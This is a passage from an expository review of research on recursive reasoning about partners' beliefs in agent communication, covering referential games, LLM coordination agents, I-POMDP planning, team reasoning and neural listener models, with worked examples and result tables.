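Two agents at order zero therefore work against each other. The next time the Receiver's goal is tile 6, the Sender repeats the route and the Receiver avoids that tile. A Receiver at order one uses the same failure to establish a convention, even though it never learns what the Sender originally meant.

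An agent that can reason at order k can also reason at any lower order. It keeps a confidence c_k in each order and combines its predictions step by step:

B_k = c_k b_k + (1 − c_k) B_(k−1).

Here b_k is what order k alone predicts, and B_k is the combined belief. If order k predicted n possible tiles, the Sender sets f = (10 − n)/9 and updates c_k, its confidence in order k. The new value is (1 − f)c_k + f if the Receiver chose one of those tiles, and (1 − f)c_k otherwise. A prediction of one tile therefore sets c_k to 1 or 0 in a single round, while a prediction that allowed all nine tiles changes it only slightly.

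De Weerd and colleagues let each pair play until it had succeeded at least once with each of 56 combinations of goals, and counted the failed rounds. In one version, Senders preferred the shortest route that would work. In the other, they preferred short routes that passed through the Receiver's goal, as people tend to. The cells give the average number of failures in the two versions, in that order:

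| | Receiver up to order 0 | Receiver up to order 1 | Receiver up to order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sender up to order 0** | 771 / 776 | 49 / 7 | 290 / 109 |
| **Sender up to order 1** | 221 / 225 | 139 / 85 | 108 / 13 |
| **Sender up to order 2** | 258 / 249 | 52 / 0 | 144 / 0 |

The pair at order zero made over 13 errors per combination, whereas a Receiver that tried the nine tiles one after another would average four. One step of reasoning by the Receiver cut the failures from 771 to 49, while the same step by the Sender cut them only to 221.

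Deeper reasoning often led to more failures. With an order-zero Sender, replacing an order-one Receiver with an order-two Receiver raised the failures from 49 to 290. The order-two Receiver starts by wrongly assuming that the Sender has a model of the Receiver. It can fall back to order one, but failed rounds give it little evidence about which order is right, which probably explains why it does not recover sooner. With an order-one Receiver, raising the Sender from order zero to order one increased the failures from 49 to 139. The rule predicts that an order-one Receiver should do best with an order-two Sender, but in the first version it did marginally better with an order-zero Sender.

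Second-order reasoning helped when the agents shared a preference for certain routes. In the example, an order-one Receiver who knows the preference can rule out the tiles that the route missed, and also tile 2, since a Sender who wanted tile 2 would have taken a shorter route. Tiles 3 and 6 remain. An order-two Sender foresees this ambiguity and goes up, right, left and left instead, which leaves only tile 3. Such Senders never failed with a Receiver that could reason about them, even in the first round and with goals they had not seen before. But the preference made almost no difference with an order-zero Receiver, because that Receiver doesn't consider why a Sender takes a particular route.

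The zeros depend on the agents having the same preference from the start, which is a kind of common ground that people also seem to have to some extent. In earlier experiments that de Weerd and colleagues cite, pairs of people succeeded in over 95% of comparable rounds, usually because the Sender went to the Receiver's tile first and paused there. However, the players learned about each other's goal from the instructions, whereas the simulated agents started with no knowledge of the game. The University of Groningen's *Tacit Communication Game* page has a simplified version of the simulation that runs in a web browser.

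### Brief speakers and literal listeners

When signals already have meanings, a speaker who reasons further can say less, but a shallow listener may not get enough information to understand the message. Suppose the pictures are a red circle, a red square and a blue circle. A message can name the colour, the shape or both. "Square" and "blue" each identify one picture, but no single word identifies the red circle. A pragmatic listener who hears "red" will favour the circle, because the speaker could have said "square" for the other red picture.

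Let each word cost 0.6, let the pictures be equally likely and set the sharpness λ to 3. The speaker and listener formulas of the basic recursion then give these success rates:

| | Speaker S1 | Speaker S3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal listener L0** | 0.867 | 0.856 |
| **Pragmatic listener L2** | 0.902 | 0.926 |
| **Average words per message** | 1.22 | 1.15 |

S1 expects a literal listener, so it names both features of the red circle 40% of the time. S3 expects L2 and names both only 16% of the time. Each listener does best with the speaker that expects it.

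*Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* tests whether this holds for neural listeners that have to learn the words. The speakers know the true lexicon of six colours and five shapes and follow the recursion exactly, with λ = 1. The listener is a network that sees the pictures and learns how well each message fits each one. In the main tests, the listener chose among five pictures that often shared features, which gave the speakers more chances to differ. With five pictures, S1 averaged 1.24 words and S3 averaged 1.09.

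In one test, Naszádi and colleagues took a listener that had learned literally in an easier setting, with three pictures and an S1 speaker. They then had it read new messages either literally or pragmatically, without changing what it had learned:

| Reading | Accuracy with S1 | Accuracy with S3 |
|---|---|---|
| Literal (L0) | 85.5% | 80.5% |
| Pragmatic (L2) | 85.6% | 81.2% |

The pragmatic step helped with S3, as expected, but by only 0.7 percentage points. Both listeners did better with S1 than with S3, by more than four points. L2 does better with S3 in the worked example, where it has the exact lexicon. This network had learned the lexicon imperfectly, and a second word gave it another chance to find the right picture. Naszádi and colleagues chose the settings to make the difference between speakers as large as possible, so the gap could be smaller with other settings.

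The order of reasoning mattered more during learning. In another test, the networks learned in the harder setting from either S1 or S3 and kept the same order throughout. Everyone then took the test with S1:

| Learner | Accuracy after learning from S1 | Accuracy after learning from S3 |
|---|---|---|
| Literal (L0) | 80.7% | 79.1% |
| Pragmatic (L2) | 84.8% | 83.2% |

A literal learner learns fewer words from a pragmatic teacher because the teacher's messages are shorter. If the teacher says only "red" for a red circle, the learner gets no practice with "circle".

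The learner also mistakes the teacher's strategy for the meaning of the word. Let D(o, w) be the network's score for how well message w fits picture o, and let L0 be proportional to e^D(o, w). If the learner adjusts its scores to raise log L0 for the target, the slope is

1 − L0(o | w) for the target, and −L0(o | w) for every other picture.

Suppose the learner already thinks, correctly, that "red" fits the red circle and the red square equally well. When the teacher says "red" and means the circle, the learner raises the circle's score and lowers the square's by the same amount. These changes would cancel out if the teacher used "red" equally often for both. But in the worked example, S1 uses "red" about three times as often for the circle as for the square, and S3 uses it about 34 times as often. A learner taught by S3 therefore concludes that "red" fits red squares poorly. A pragmatic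 learner can explain this imbalance by the teacher having "square" available, so it has less reason to change its lexicon.

Naszádi and colleagues also compared the trained networks when all of them interpreted messages pragmatically with S1. Literal learners taught by S1 did about as well as pragmatic learners taught by S3, so reasoning during learning made up for the terser teacher. Literal learning in the easier three-picture setting also worked well. The listener trained that way scored 85.5% on the five-picture test with S1, while the pragmatic learner trained on five pictures scored 84.8%.

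Naszádi and colleagues recommend matching the two parties' levels, and the results partly support this. Of the four pairings, only L0 with S3 is more than one order apart, and it had the lowest score in both tables. Still, every learner did better with S1, the less sophisticated teacher. A teacher who doesn't know the learner's order therefore loses little by being explicit, apart from having to use more words.

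### Estimating the partner's order

An agent that repeatedly observes its partner can try to work out the partner's order. Mu and colleagues built such an agent after finding that pairs with fixed orders often failed in simple tasks. Their agents use Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta that newer models have since surpassed. At order zero, the model chooses an action from the state of the game alone. At order k, it first simulates a partner at order k − 1 and then chooses the action that goes best with the predicted one.

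In the simplest of the four tasks, two agents choose A or B at the same time for 15 rounds. Each gets 5 points whenever their choices differ, so the maximum is 75. Suppose both have just chosen A, and each remembers only the other's last choice:

- **Order zero:** my partner chose A, so I switch to B.
- **Order one:** my partner will switch to B, so I stay with A.
- **Order two:** my partner will stay with A, so I switch to B.

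Agents one order apart choose differently and keep scoring. Agents with equal orders, or two orders apart, make the same choice every time and scored 0 in the experiment. Choosing by coin toss would have earned them 37.5 points on average. When the agents instead remembered how often their partner had chosen each option, these pairs averaged between 0 and 22 points, because the counts evened out and a random choice occasionally led them to choose differently.

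Two other tasks take place on small grids, where each agent has to reach its own goal without blocking its partner. In the narrower grid, one agent must first step out of the way. The last task uses Overcooked, a cooking game in which two agents share a kitchen to make and deliver onion soup. Mu and colleagues made coordination harder by using a symmetrical layout. They record a failed attempt as taking the maximum time, 30 steps on the grids and 100 in the kitchen.

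The adaptive agent simulates partners at orders zero, one and two, and checks which of them predicts the real partner's actions. It chooses between them by one of two standard methods. Follow-the-Leader uses the order with the fewest wrong predictions so far. Hedge gives each order a weight w, picks an order at random in proportion to the weights, and after each wrong prediction sets

w ← w e^(−1).

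If a single observation contradicts orders zero and two but fits order one, the probability of picking order one rises from 1/3 to 1/(1 + 2e^(−1)) ≈ 0.58. After three such observations it is 0.91.

Each configuration ran 30 times. The table gives the range of averages over the pairs of each kind, with the version of the choice game that remembers only the last round:

| Pair | Choice game (points) | Wider grid (steps) | Narrower grid (steps) | Overcooked (steps) |
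|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed orders, equal or two apart | 0 | 23–30 | 30 | 84–100 |
| Fixed orders, one apart | 75 | 6 | 7–8 | 44–51 |
| Follow-the-Leader with a fixed partner | 70–75 | 6–8 | 7–11 | 44–52 |
| Hedge with a fixed partner | 70–73 | 6–8 | 8–10 | 46–58 |
| Two Follow-the-Leader agents | 0 | 21 | 27 | 51 |
| Two Hedge agents | 68 | 8 | 9 | 51 |

With a fixed partner, adaptive agents lost at most a few points or took at most a few extra steps. Follow-the-Leader did slightly better than Hedge because it settles on an order sooner. With a partner at order one, it scored 70, one failed round below the maximum.

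Two Follow-the-Leader agents in the choice game overshoot as the best-response rule suggests. Suppose both have chosen A, and both break ties by assuming the lowest order. Each expects the other to switch, so both stay with A. Staying fits order one, so each now expects the other to stay, and both switch to B. Switching fits orders zero and two but not order one, so all three orders now have one error each. This tie returns the agents to their first assumption, and they repeat the cycle without scoring. Hedge avoids this because its random picks eventually put the agents at different orders. Agents in Overcooked probably escape the cycle because they have more actions to choose from and choose less consistently.

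A partner's action reveals its order only when different orders would lead to different actions. Mu and colleagues describe two Overcooked runs, one with an order-zero partner and one with an order-one partner. In both, the weights did not change until step 5, when the agents needed to approach the pot. The order-zero partner went ahead and got in the adaptive agent's way, whereas the order-one partner waited. In the choice game, partners at orders zero and two behave identically, so the agent cannot tell them apart but does not need to.

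In Overcooked, Mu and colleagues also tried partners that were not language models, namely a simple planning program and an agent trained with population-based training, a reinforcement-learning method. The adaptive agent mostly classified both as order zero. Averaged over different partners, it took 48 or 49 steps depending on the method, which is clearly fewer than the 56 to 65 for language-model agents with fixed orders but hardly fewer than the 49 for the population-trained agent.

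Matching orders matters less when many combinations of actions work. Mu and colleagues added a third option to the choice game, so that two of the three would differ from the partner's choice, and made the model's output more random. With one round of memory, mismatched pairs now scored between 41 and 66 points, and matched pairs between 47 and 74. Random choices would average 50, and one matched pairing, order one with order two, scored below that. Because they made both changes at once, the test does not show how much each contributed.

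None of these tasks involves messages. The agents see the same state and know what each action does, so they have little else to infer besides the partner's order. With messages, they may also have to infer the partner's lexicon and, as with the faces, a narrower word meaning can produce the same reply as deeper reasoning. An adaptive agent that considered only orders would always attribute such a reply to deeper reasoning. To distinguish the two, it would need to score combinations of order and lexicon, and use messages for which those combinations predict different replies.

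### How deep an agent should go

Partners are also limited in how deeply they can reason in practice. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that many test questions that seem to require several orders of reasoning can be answered with fewer. On questions without such shortcuts, four leading language models averaged 73.5% at order one and 20.0% at order four when prompted directly. People also struggled. The paper's prompting method raised accuracy at order four by 22 points over strong alternatives, so the limit is not fixed, but a partner's nominal order may overstate the reasoning it can do reliably.

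An estimate of the partner's order is most useful if that order stays the same. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found signs that it does in the Qwen 2.5 family of language models. In a ten-round game where players can contribute to a shared pot, people usually give less as they see what others do. The models kept their contributions flat or raised them, and did not cut them in the last round even when told it was the last. An agent could settle on one estimate for such partners, as Follow-the-Leader does, but would have to keep checking its estimate when dealing with people or another adaptive agent.

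In the simulations of de Weerd, Naszádi and Mu and their colleagues, the most valuable step of recursive reasoning was usually the first, taken by whichever agent could correct for a partner that was not reasoning about it. Further steps helped when the partner was also reasoning more deeply, or when a shared preference made the partner's inferences predictable. Otherwise they ranged from useless to disastrous, so the simulations do not support reasoning as deeply as possible. With an unknown partner, an agent is safer sending explicit messages, reasoning one step beyond the partner's observed behaviour, and changing its depth of reasoning only after failures that a different depth would explain. If the partner might be adapting too, some randomness in when the agent changes depth keeps the two from adjusting at the same time.

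## Nested beliefs in planning and reasoning as a team

A robot that sends a message usually has to account for where its partner will go afterwards, what the partner will find there and whether a second message is worth sending. The speaker and listener formulas model events only until the listener picks an object. The interactive partially observable Markov decision process (I-POMDP) extends the same kind of recursion to sequences of actions, observations and messages.

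### Beliefs about a partner's beliefs

An ordinary POMDP describes one agent that cannot observe the state of the world directly. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities after every action and observation, and chooses actions by the total reward it expects. Other agents appear only as noise, as if doors sometimes opened by themselves. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, a paper that first appeared in 2005, replace the noise with explicit models of the other agents. For agent i with partner j, the set of possible states becomes

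IS_i = S × M_j,

where S contains the states of the physical world and M_j the possible models of j. The most detailed kind of model, θ_j, consists of j's beliefs and j's "frame", which covers its actions, senses and goals and how its world works. Since j's beliefs may concern i as well as the world, i can have a belief about j's belief about i.

After acting and observing, i updates its belief b_i as follows:

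b_i′(s′, θ_j′) ∝ Σ_{s, θ_j} b_i(s, θ_j) Σ_{a_j} P(a_j | θ_j) T(s′ | s, a_i, a_j) O_i(o_i | s′, a_i, a_j) Σ_{o_j} O_j(o_j | s′, a_i, a_j) τ(θ_j′ | θ_j, a_j, o_j).

The term P(a_j | θ_j) is the probability of j's action, found by solving j's own planning problem. T is the probability that the two actions turn state s into s′, and O_i is the probability of what i then observed. To update its belief about j, i simulates j's own updating in the last sum, which runs over every observation j might have made. For each one, τ is 1 if the observation would turn the old model of j into the new one, and 0 otherwise.

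*How to Do Things with Words* (Gmytrasiewicz, 2020) adds messages to the model. P(a_j | θ_j) becomes P(m_j, a_j | θ_j), the probability that j would send the message i received and take action a_j. The message i sent enters only through τ, because it can change j's beliefs but not the physical state. Like S1, agents choose messages by a soft maximum, but they base the choice on expected reward over time rather than only on the chance that the listener understands.

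### One message in the tiger game

Gmytrasiewicz illustrates the update with a game in which two agents face two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with gold. At each step, an agent can listen or open a door. An agent that listens hears a growl from the tiger's side 60% of the time. If both listen, each gets −2. If one listens while the other opens a door, each gets 9 if the gold is behind it and −101 if the tiger is. If both open the door with the gold, each gets 20, and if they open different doors, each gets −100.

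Suppose both agents have heard one growl from the left, so each gives the left door a probability of 0.6. Agent i reasons at order two, meaning it models agent j as having a simple model of i.

1. **The message goes out.** Each agent sends the message that the tiger is on the left with probability 0.6, while listening again.
2. **The model of j reads it.** In i's simulation, j treats the message as evidence that i heard one growl from the left.
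3. **The modelled belief changes.** By now j has also heard a second growl, which i cannot observe. If it came from the left, j has evidence of three left growls and believes 0.77. If it came from the right, it cancels one of the others and j believes 0.6. Agent i has itself heard a second growl from the left and received j's message, so it gives these two cases probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45.
4. **The model predicts an action.** Counting only the next payoff, opening the right-hand door while the partner listens is worthwhile if 9p − 101(1 − p) > −2, where p is the probability that the tiger is on the left. This requires p > 0.9. The modelled j is below 0.9 in both cases and expects i to listen, so i predicts that j will listen, and does the same.

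If they keep hearing growls from the left and exchanging beliefs, i's probability rises from 0.77 to 0.88 and then to 0.94, at which point i opens the right-hand door, at the fifth time step. An agent listening alone would need seven growls from the left and would open the door at the eighth time step.

Modelling where j's belief came from also keeps i from counting the same evidence twice. When j reports 0.77, that belief is based partly on the growl that i reported earlier. If i treated the 0.77 as entirely new evidence, its own belief would jump to 0.94 one step early, when the growls the two agents have heard justify only 0.88.

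### Where the nesting stops

An agent with infinitely nested beliefs would need calculations that no computer can finish, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build the beliefs from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 partners, and so on up to a chosen level l, the order of reasoning. This ends the regress of priors over priors, but a level-l agent has no model of a partner at its own level or above. Some such limit is unavoidable, because to predict every possible partner perfectly, an agent would have to predict partners that are predicting it. This self-reference leads to an impossibility result much like the one for the halting problem.

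At the bottom is a literal listener. Gmytrasiewicz has it mix the message into its belief,

b′ = (1 − δ) b + δ m,

where δ is how far it trusts messages. In the tiger example δ is 1, so the listener simply adopts whatever it hears. If it had heard two growls from the left and believed 0.69, the message "0.6" would lower its belief to 0.6, although the message is further evidence for the left. The order-two agent in the same position goes up to 0.77.

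Planning computation grows exponentially with the number of levels. If an agent considers M models of its partner at each of l levels, it has to solve on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. If the models differ only in the partner's lexicon, three signals for three meanings give 6 perfect codes, so two levels take about 36 POMDPs and three take about 216. With ten signals for ten meanings, there are over 3.6 million codes at the first level alone. Even a single POMDP is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is fixed, which in practice rules out exact solutions for large cases. When the number of steps is unlimited, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

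### Whether the partner can read a message differently

Gmytrasiewicz assumes that the agents share a language in which each message stands for a probability distribution over things they can both have beliefs about. A speaker may lie, and a listener may doubt what it hears, but both know what the message means. The framework therefore models insincerity in detail but leaves out cases where the agents interpret a message differently.

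This matters if, for example, j faces the doors from the other side, so that its "left" is i's right. When j honestly reports 0.6 for the left, it has heard a growl on i's right. Agent i should combine two left growls with one right growl and assign probability 0.6 to its own left, but it assigns 0.77.

In principle, i can fix this simply by including j's lexicon in its models of j. Suppose i gives a probability of 0.2 to j's labels being reversed. After i hears two left growls and the message, its belief is 0.74 instead of 0.77. The message agrees with what i heard, so the probability that they share labels rises from 0.80 to 0.82. But a partner that shares i's labels and always lies would send the same messages as an honest partner with reversed labels. If i's models include liars but no other lexicons, i will eventually conclude that an honest partner with reversed labels is lying. To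 tell the two apart, i has to consider what j wants or watch which door j opens.

Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for literal POMDP in Communicative IPOMDPs*, relax the assumption of shared meanings at the bottom level. Their literal listener counts how often it receives each message in each state, and estimates

P(m | s) = (c(s, m) + 1) / (Σ_m′ c(s, m′) + |M|),

where c(s, m) is the count and |M| is the number of messages. This is the same as starting an urn with one ball of each kind, except that the listener adds a ball after every message and not just after a success. Because the listener is also unsure of the state, it has to learn the code and the state together. In their smallest example, a sensor that is right 85% of the time indicates the positive state, and a message labelled "positive" arrives. The listener initially thinks the sender may be always right,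 always wrong or random, with equal probability. Its belief in the positive state stays at 0.85, as the sensor alone would justify, but its probability that the sender is always right rises from 0.33 to 0.57. The first message teaches it only about the code.

In ten simulated runs of 30 steps each, the listener's estimates came close to the true message frequencies. In another test, an agent that received the same message at every step became certain about the tiger's position faster than an agent that received none. This is weak evidence that the messages helped, since an agent can also become certain of something false. Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz point out that a partner that reasons at a deeper level might first earn the listener's trust and then exploit it. They leave the question of how higher-level agents would plan with such a listener to later work.

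### When interests diverge

So far both agents have wanted the same outcome. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) uses an I-POMDP to simulate a buyer and a seller who want different outcomes. The buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it, gaining its value to the buyer minus the distance walked. The seller sees the choice and the distances but not the values, and then sets a price for each fruit. The buyer then buys one, gaining its value minus its price, and the seller gets the price. The two values add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. The buyer's first choice is the only signal, and it has no dictionary meaning.

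Their buyers choose with some randomness, but the logic is easier to follow if each buyer always takes the better option. Suppose the apple is 1 step away, the orange is 9 steps away, and the seller initially thinks all values are equally likely.

- **A buyer at order zero** ignores the seller. It walks to the orange only if the orange is worth more than 9 to it.
- **A seller at order one** knows this. If the buyer takes the orange, the seller prices oranges at just under 9. If the buyer takes the apple, the seller learns little and prices both fruits at about 5.
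- **A buyer at order two** foresees the prices. Suppose it values oranges at 9.5 and apples at 0.5. If it walks to the orange it gains 0.5, and then another 0.5 or so by buying an orange, for a total of about 1. If it takes the apple it loses 0.5, but then gains 4.5 by buying an orange at 5, for a total of about 4. So it takes the apple.
- **A seller at order three** expects this ruse. It learns nothing from the choice of such a close apple and prices both fruits alike. If the apple is the more distant fruit, however, it treats that choice as strong evidence that the buyer likes apples.
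- **A buyer at order four** has little room left. It mostly behaves like the order-two buyer, because a sceptical seller would charge heavily for any fruit that it openly preferred.

(Alon and colleagues number these agents from −1 to 3.)

Alon and colleagues measure the deception by the mutual information between the buyer's values and its first choice. In the simplified example, the order-zero buyer takes the apple in 90% of cases, so its choice conveys about 0.47 bits. The order-two buyer always takes the apple, so its choice conveys no information. They measure scepticism by how far the choice moves the seller's beliefs, and the order-three seller's beliefs move less than the order-one seller's. Both behaviours follow from maximising reward while modelling a partner with other interests, without being programmed in. Alon and colleagues suggest that the gains from further reasoning shrink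 quickly in settings like theirs.

In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, each simulated agent assumes that its partner reasons exactly one order below it. When the partner was simpler than that, agents that reasoned too deeply came to believe that a guileless partner was tricking them, and lost reward as a result. Agents that reason too shallowly have no model of a deeper partner. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) proposes that these agents look for anomalies in their partner's behaviour, so that they can notice something is wrong even when they cannot work out what the partner is planning.

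### Asking what "we" would mean

Agents that share a goal may not need to nest beliefs at all. Each can ask what a sensible team would do in their situation and what a signal would mean as part of that plan. Stacy, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*, call their version of this idea the Imagined We. Each agent imagines a single mind that directs both of them and knows only what both of them know. A signal is useful if it changes this joint mind in a way that leads to better actions. For a goal g that only the sender knows,

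P(signal | g) ∝ exp(β Σ_a P(a | signal) U(a, g)), where P(a | signal) = Σ_g′ P(a | g′) P(g′ | signal).

Here a is a joint action, U(a, g) is its payoff to the team, and β sets how reliably the sender picks the best signal. The sum over g′ covers the goals the signal could indicate, and P(a | g′) comes from planning how best to divide the work between the two agents.

In their task, a signaler and a receiver move around a grid of coloured shapes, and only the signaler knows which one is the target. Reaching it earns the pair 8 points, and each step loses them 1. The signaler can walk to an item, quit, or send one signal that names a colour or a shape, at no loss of points. Suppose the pair has only colour words, and the grid has a red circle and a red square. The circle is 2 steps from the signaler and 7 from the receiver, and the square is 9 steps from the signaler and 3 from the receiver.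 The signaler says "red". If the target were the circle, the signaler in a sensible team would have walked there, earning 6 points instead of 1, so "red" must mean the square. A receiver that considers only the word has to guess between the two. If the target is the square, the pair would average (5 − 7)/2 = −1 points from that guess, and the signaler would do better to quit.

Stacy and colleagues compared the Imagined We with two other models they built. One applied the Rational Speech Act recursion, and its signaller considered the effort of walking but its receiver did not. The other divided the work sensibly but chose at random among true signals. The results cover only trials in which signalling was the best option. With nine items, where a colour or shape fits three items on average, the Imagined We earned 71.5% of what a pair with perfect information could. The recursive model earned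 3.7%, mostly because its signaller gave up, and the work-sharing model earned 19.4%, because its receiver often went to the wrong item.

A second simulation used six items and varied the depth of reasoning and the position of a barrier:

| Pair | Barrier near the receiver | Barrier near the signaler |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined We, shallowest pair | 77.7% | 64.0% |
| Recursive model, deepest pair | 50.0% | 44.5% |

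The Imagined We still did better when both agents reasoned more deeply, gaining 19 percentage points in one setting and 25 in the other. In both models and both settings, the worst pair was a level-2 signaler with a level-0 receiver, so team reasoning did not remove the risk of overestimating a partner's depth.

These simulations show the value of considering costs, but not that agents need a joint mind to do so. A receiver with nested beliefs could reach the same reading of "red" by asking why the signaler did not fetch the circle itself. The recursive baseline could not, because Stacy and colleagues gave its receiver no way to use costs. They did not test a full I-POMDP. The Imagined We does show that a pair can get most of the benefit at the shallowest level. Stacy and colleagues also cite an experiment in which toddlers fetched the object farther from an adult more often when the adult's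 hands were free than when they were full, presumably because an adult with free hands could reach the nearer one.

### Conventions invented on the spot

People can also use a shared situation to reverse a signal's meaning from one moment to the next. In *Instantaneous Conventions* (Misyak, Noguchi and Chater, 2016), students played a computer game with three boxes, each holding a banana or a scorpion. The sender could see inside the boxes and place white tokens on them. The receiver could see the tokens but not the contents, and used axes to open boxes, one axe per box. Both wanted as many bananas as possible and no scorpions. Shadows on the ground showed how many bananas there were. Both players could see the shadows on half of the trials, and on the other half a wall hid the shadows from the receiver.

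When there was one banana and one token, senders put the token on the banana at least 95% of the time. With two bananas, one token and two axes, that rule identifies only one banana and leaves the receiver to guess about the other. If the token marks the scorpion instead, the receiver can open the other two boxes and get both. The table shows how often senders marked the scorpion when there were two bananas:

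| Tokens | Axes | Receiver knows there are two bananas | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | yes | 2% | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | yes | 91% | 56% |
| 1 | 2 | no | 48% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 32% | 38% |

In the first experiment, 22 students took turns in both roles and played with a random partner on each trial. Marking the scorpion was the most common response from the first trial where it made sense, so the players did not learn it gradually. In the second experiment, 16 senders and 16 receivers took part on different days without feedback, so no pair could build a convention. The reversal weakened but did not disappear. Receivers opened both unmarked boxes on 45% of the crucial trials, and about 72% of people in each role used the reversed meaning at least once.

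The basic recursion has trouble explaining this. Suppose it starts from a literal receiver that opens whichever box has a token. The best reply is to mark a banana, and the best reply to that sender is to open the marked box, so further steps keep the same rule even though it gets the worse result. An agent that compares pairs of sender and receiver rules can see that marking the scorpion is better for the team. Misyak and colleagues call this "joint inference". They argue that senders considered more than their own view, because they marked the scorpion less often when the receiver could not know how many bananas there were. Even so, nearly half of the senders' choices in the first experiment relied on this private knowledge, so people kept to the common ground only imperfectly.

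### When each approach works better

Team reasoning works when both agents know the goal, the costs and the available actions, and when one joint plan is clearly better than the others. It needs no history with the partner and little computation. It does not help the two warehouse robots choose between blue and yellow, because a team would do equally well with either code. If each robot already has its own lexicon, asking what "we" would mean by blue gives two answers, so one robot has to learn the other's lexicon from evidence.

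It also fails when the agents imagine different situations. For example, a barrier that the receiver cannot see might make the nearby red circle hard for the signaler to reach. The signaler says "red" and means the circle, but the receiver thinks the signaler could easily have fetched the circle itself, so it goes to the square. A receiver that models the signaler's perception separately can at least consider that the signaler knows about an obstacle. Nested beliefs are more clearly necessary when interests conflict. If the orange-loving buyer treated the seller as a teammate and revealed its tastes, it would earn about 1 instead of 4.

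An agent could start with the team's interpretation and use a nested model only when the partner's actions don't fit that interpretation. This would save computation in ordinary cooperation, but a partner that deceives successfully might never trigger the switch to the nested model.

### A recursive belief engine

Seo, Seon and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Native Agentic Communication for 6G*, propose that machines on future mobile networks model the partners they communicate with. Each machine would have a "recursive belief engine" that estimates what its partner believes, how a message would change that belief and what the partner would then do. The machine would send the message only if the two were otherwise likely to act inconsistently. The partner would take silence to mean that its current beliefs are still correct, with periodic checks in case a message was lost. Because full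 recursion would be too slow, Seo and colleagues suggest shallow partner models that machines learn through interaction.

The design also requires a shared ontology, a common vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them, which the machines would recalibrate as their use of it drifts. The engine is therefore mainly meant for partners that understand a message the same way but react differently. In one example, two robots lifting a heavy object both understand that the load has shifted left, but one steps back when the other expects it to push.

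Seo and colleagues simulated their design against a system that sends raw data and one that sends only task-relevant content. On a robot coordination task, the machines' actions agreed 94% of the time, compared with 42% and 68% for the other two. The design succeeded in 92% of tasks while sending 58% as much data as the content-based system. When the machines had trained in different simulators, it still succeeded more than 90% of the time, while the others fell below 50%. The paper does not describe the simulator, the belief engine's depth or the number of runs. It also does not test the engine without the recalibrated ontology, so the results do not establish whether modelling the partner's beliefs produced the gains or keeping the vocabulary aligned would have been enough.

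## Neural speakers that learn a model of their listener

The belief engine that Seo and colleagues propose depends on partner models that machines learn through interaction. Other researchers have built speakers of this kind from neural networks, mostly for referential games. The usual design is a loop:

1. The speaker network proposes several messages for its target.
2. A second network, the listener model, predicts how the listener would respond to each one.
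3. The speaker sends the message most likely to get the right response, sometimes with a penalty for length.
4. The real listener responds, and the speaker uses the response to correct the listener model.

Suppose robot A wants robot B to drive down a clear aisle, and A's listener model predicts that B will drive on seeing a blue light. A flashes blue, but B takes the detour. A corrects its model, which now predicts that yellow is more likely than blue to make B drive, so A flashes yellow next time. A doesn't need a list of lexicons that B might have, as it would for Bayesian inference, because it only has to predict which light makes B drive.

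Many of the scores below date from 2020 to 2023 and come from networks far smaller than current vision-language models, so the differences between conditions within a study are more informative than the scores themselves.

### Adapting to a listener within a few rounds

Zhu, Neubig and Bisk (2021), in *Few-shot Language Coordination by Modeling Theory of Mind*, tested the full loop with listeners that knew different languages. They machine-translated the English captions of 30,000 photographs into nine other languages. Each listener had a vocabulary of 5,000 words, split randomly and usually unevenly among the ten languages, and consisting of the most frequent words in each. They trained each listener only on captions with at most one unfamiliar word. All 120 listeners had the same network design, and they used 80 for training, 20 for validation and 20 for testing.

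In each game, the listener had to pick the target from ten similar photographs. The speaker knew all ten languages and proposed five captions in each. It then sent the caption m with the highest value of

P(a* | o, m, D) e^(−κC(m)).

Here a* is the right response, o is what the listener sees, and D is the record of this listener's earlier responses. C(m) is the cost of the message, and κ is the weight on that cost, which was 0 in this game. The formula resembles that of the first-order speaker S1, except that D makes the prediction specific to one listener.

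A session lasted only 20 games, so the listener model had to learn from very few responses. Zhu and colleagues trained it with model-agnostic meta-learning, which has an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop adjusts the model's parameters θ to one listener by taking five steps of

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ; D),

where L is the average of −log P over the responses that the listener actually gave, and η is the step size. The outer loop changes the starting value of θ so that, after those five steps, the model predicts other responses by the same listener well. It does this over many training listeners, and so looks for a starting point from which small corrections go a long way.

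The robot example shows how much the starting parameters affect what A learns from one response. Let g(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and suppose A's listener model has two parameters, u and v. It gives B a probability g(uv) of driving on blue and g(−uv) of driving on yellow. At v = 0, both are 1/2. A flashes blue and B takes the detour. One gradient step with η = 0.01, the value in the study, changes v to −0.005u and leaves u unchanged. The predicted probability of driving on yellow barely moves from 0.50 if u = 1, but rises to 0.88 if u = 20. When the training listeners include both codes, the outer loop favours the larger u because one response then largely reveals which code B uses.

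The speakers had these success rates with the test listeners:

| How the speaker chose a caption | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own most probable caption, with no listener model | 37.4% |
| A fixed model of the listeners from its own training | 42.8% |
| The adaptive listener model | 58.2% |
| The real test listener in place of a model | 91.2% |

The speaker succeeded 87% of the time with the listeners from its own training, but less often with unfamiliar ones. The fixed model recovered about 5 percentage points of that loss, and the adaptive model about 15 more. The last row shows that the 50 captions nearly always included one that would work, so most of the remaining failures occurred because the speaker mispredicted which caption that was.

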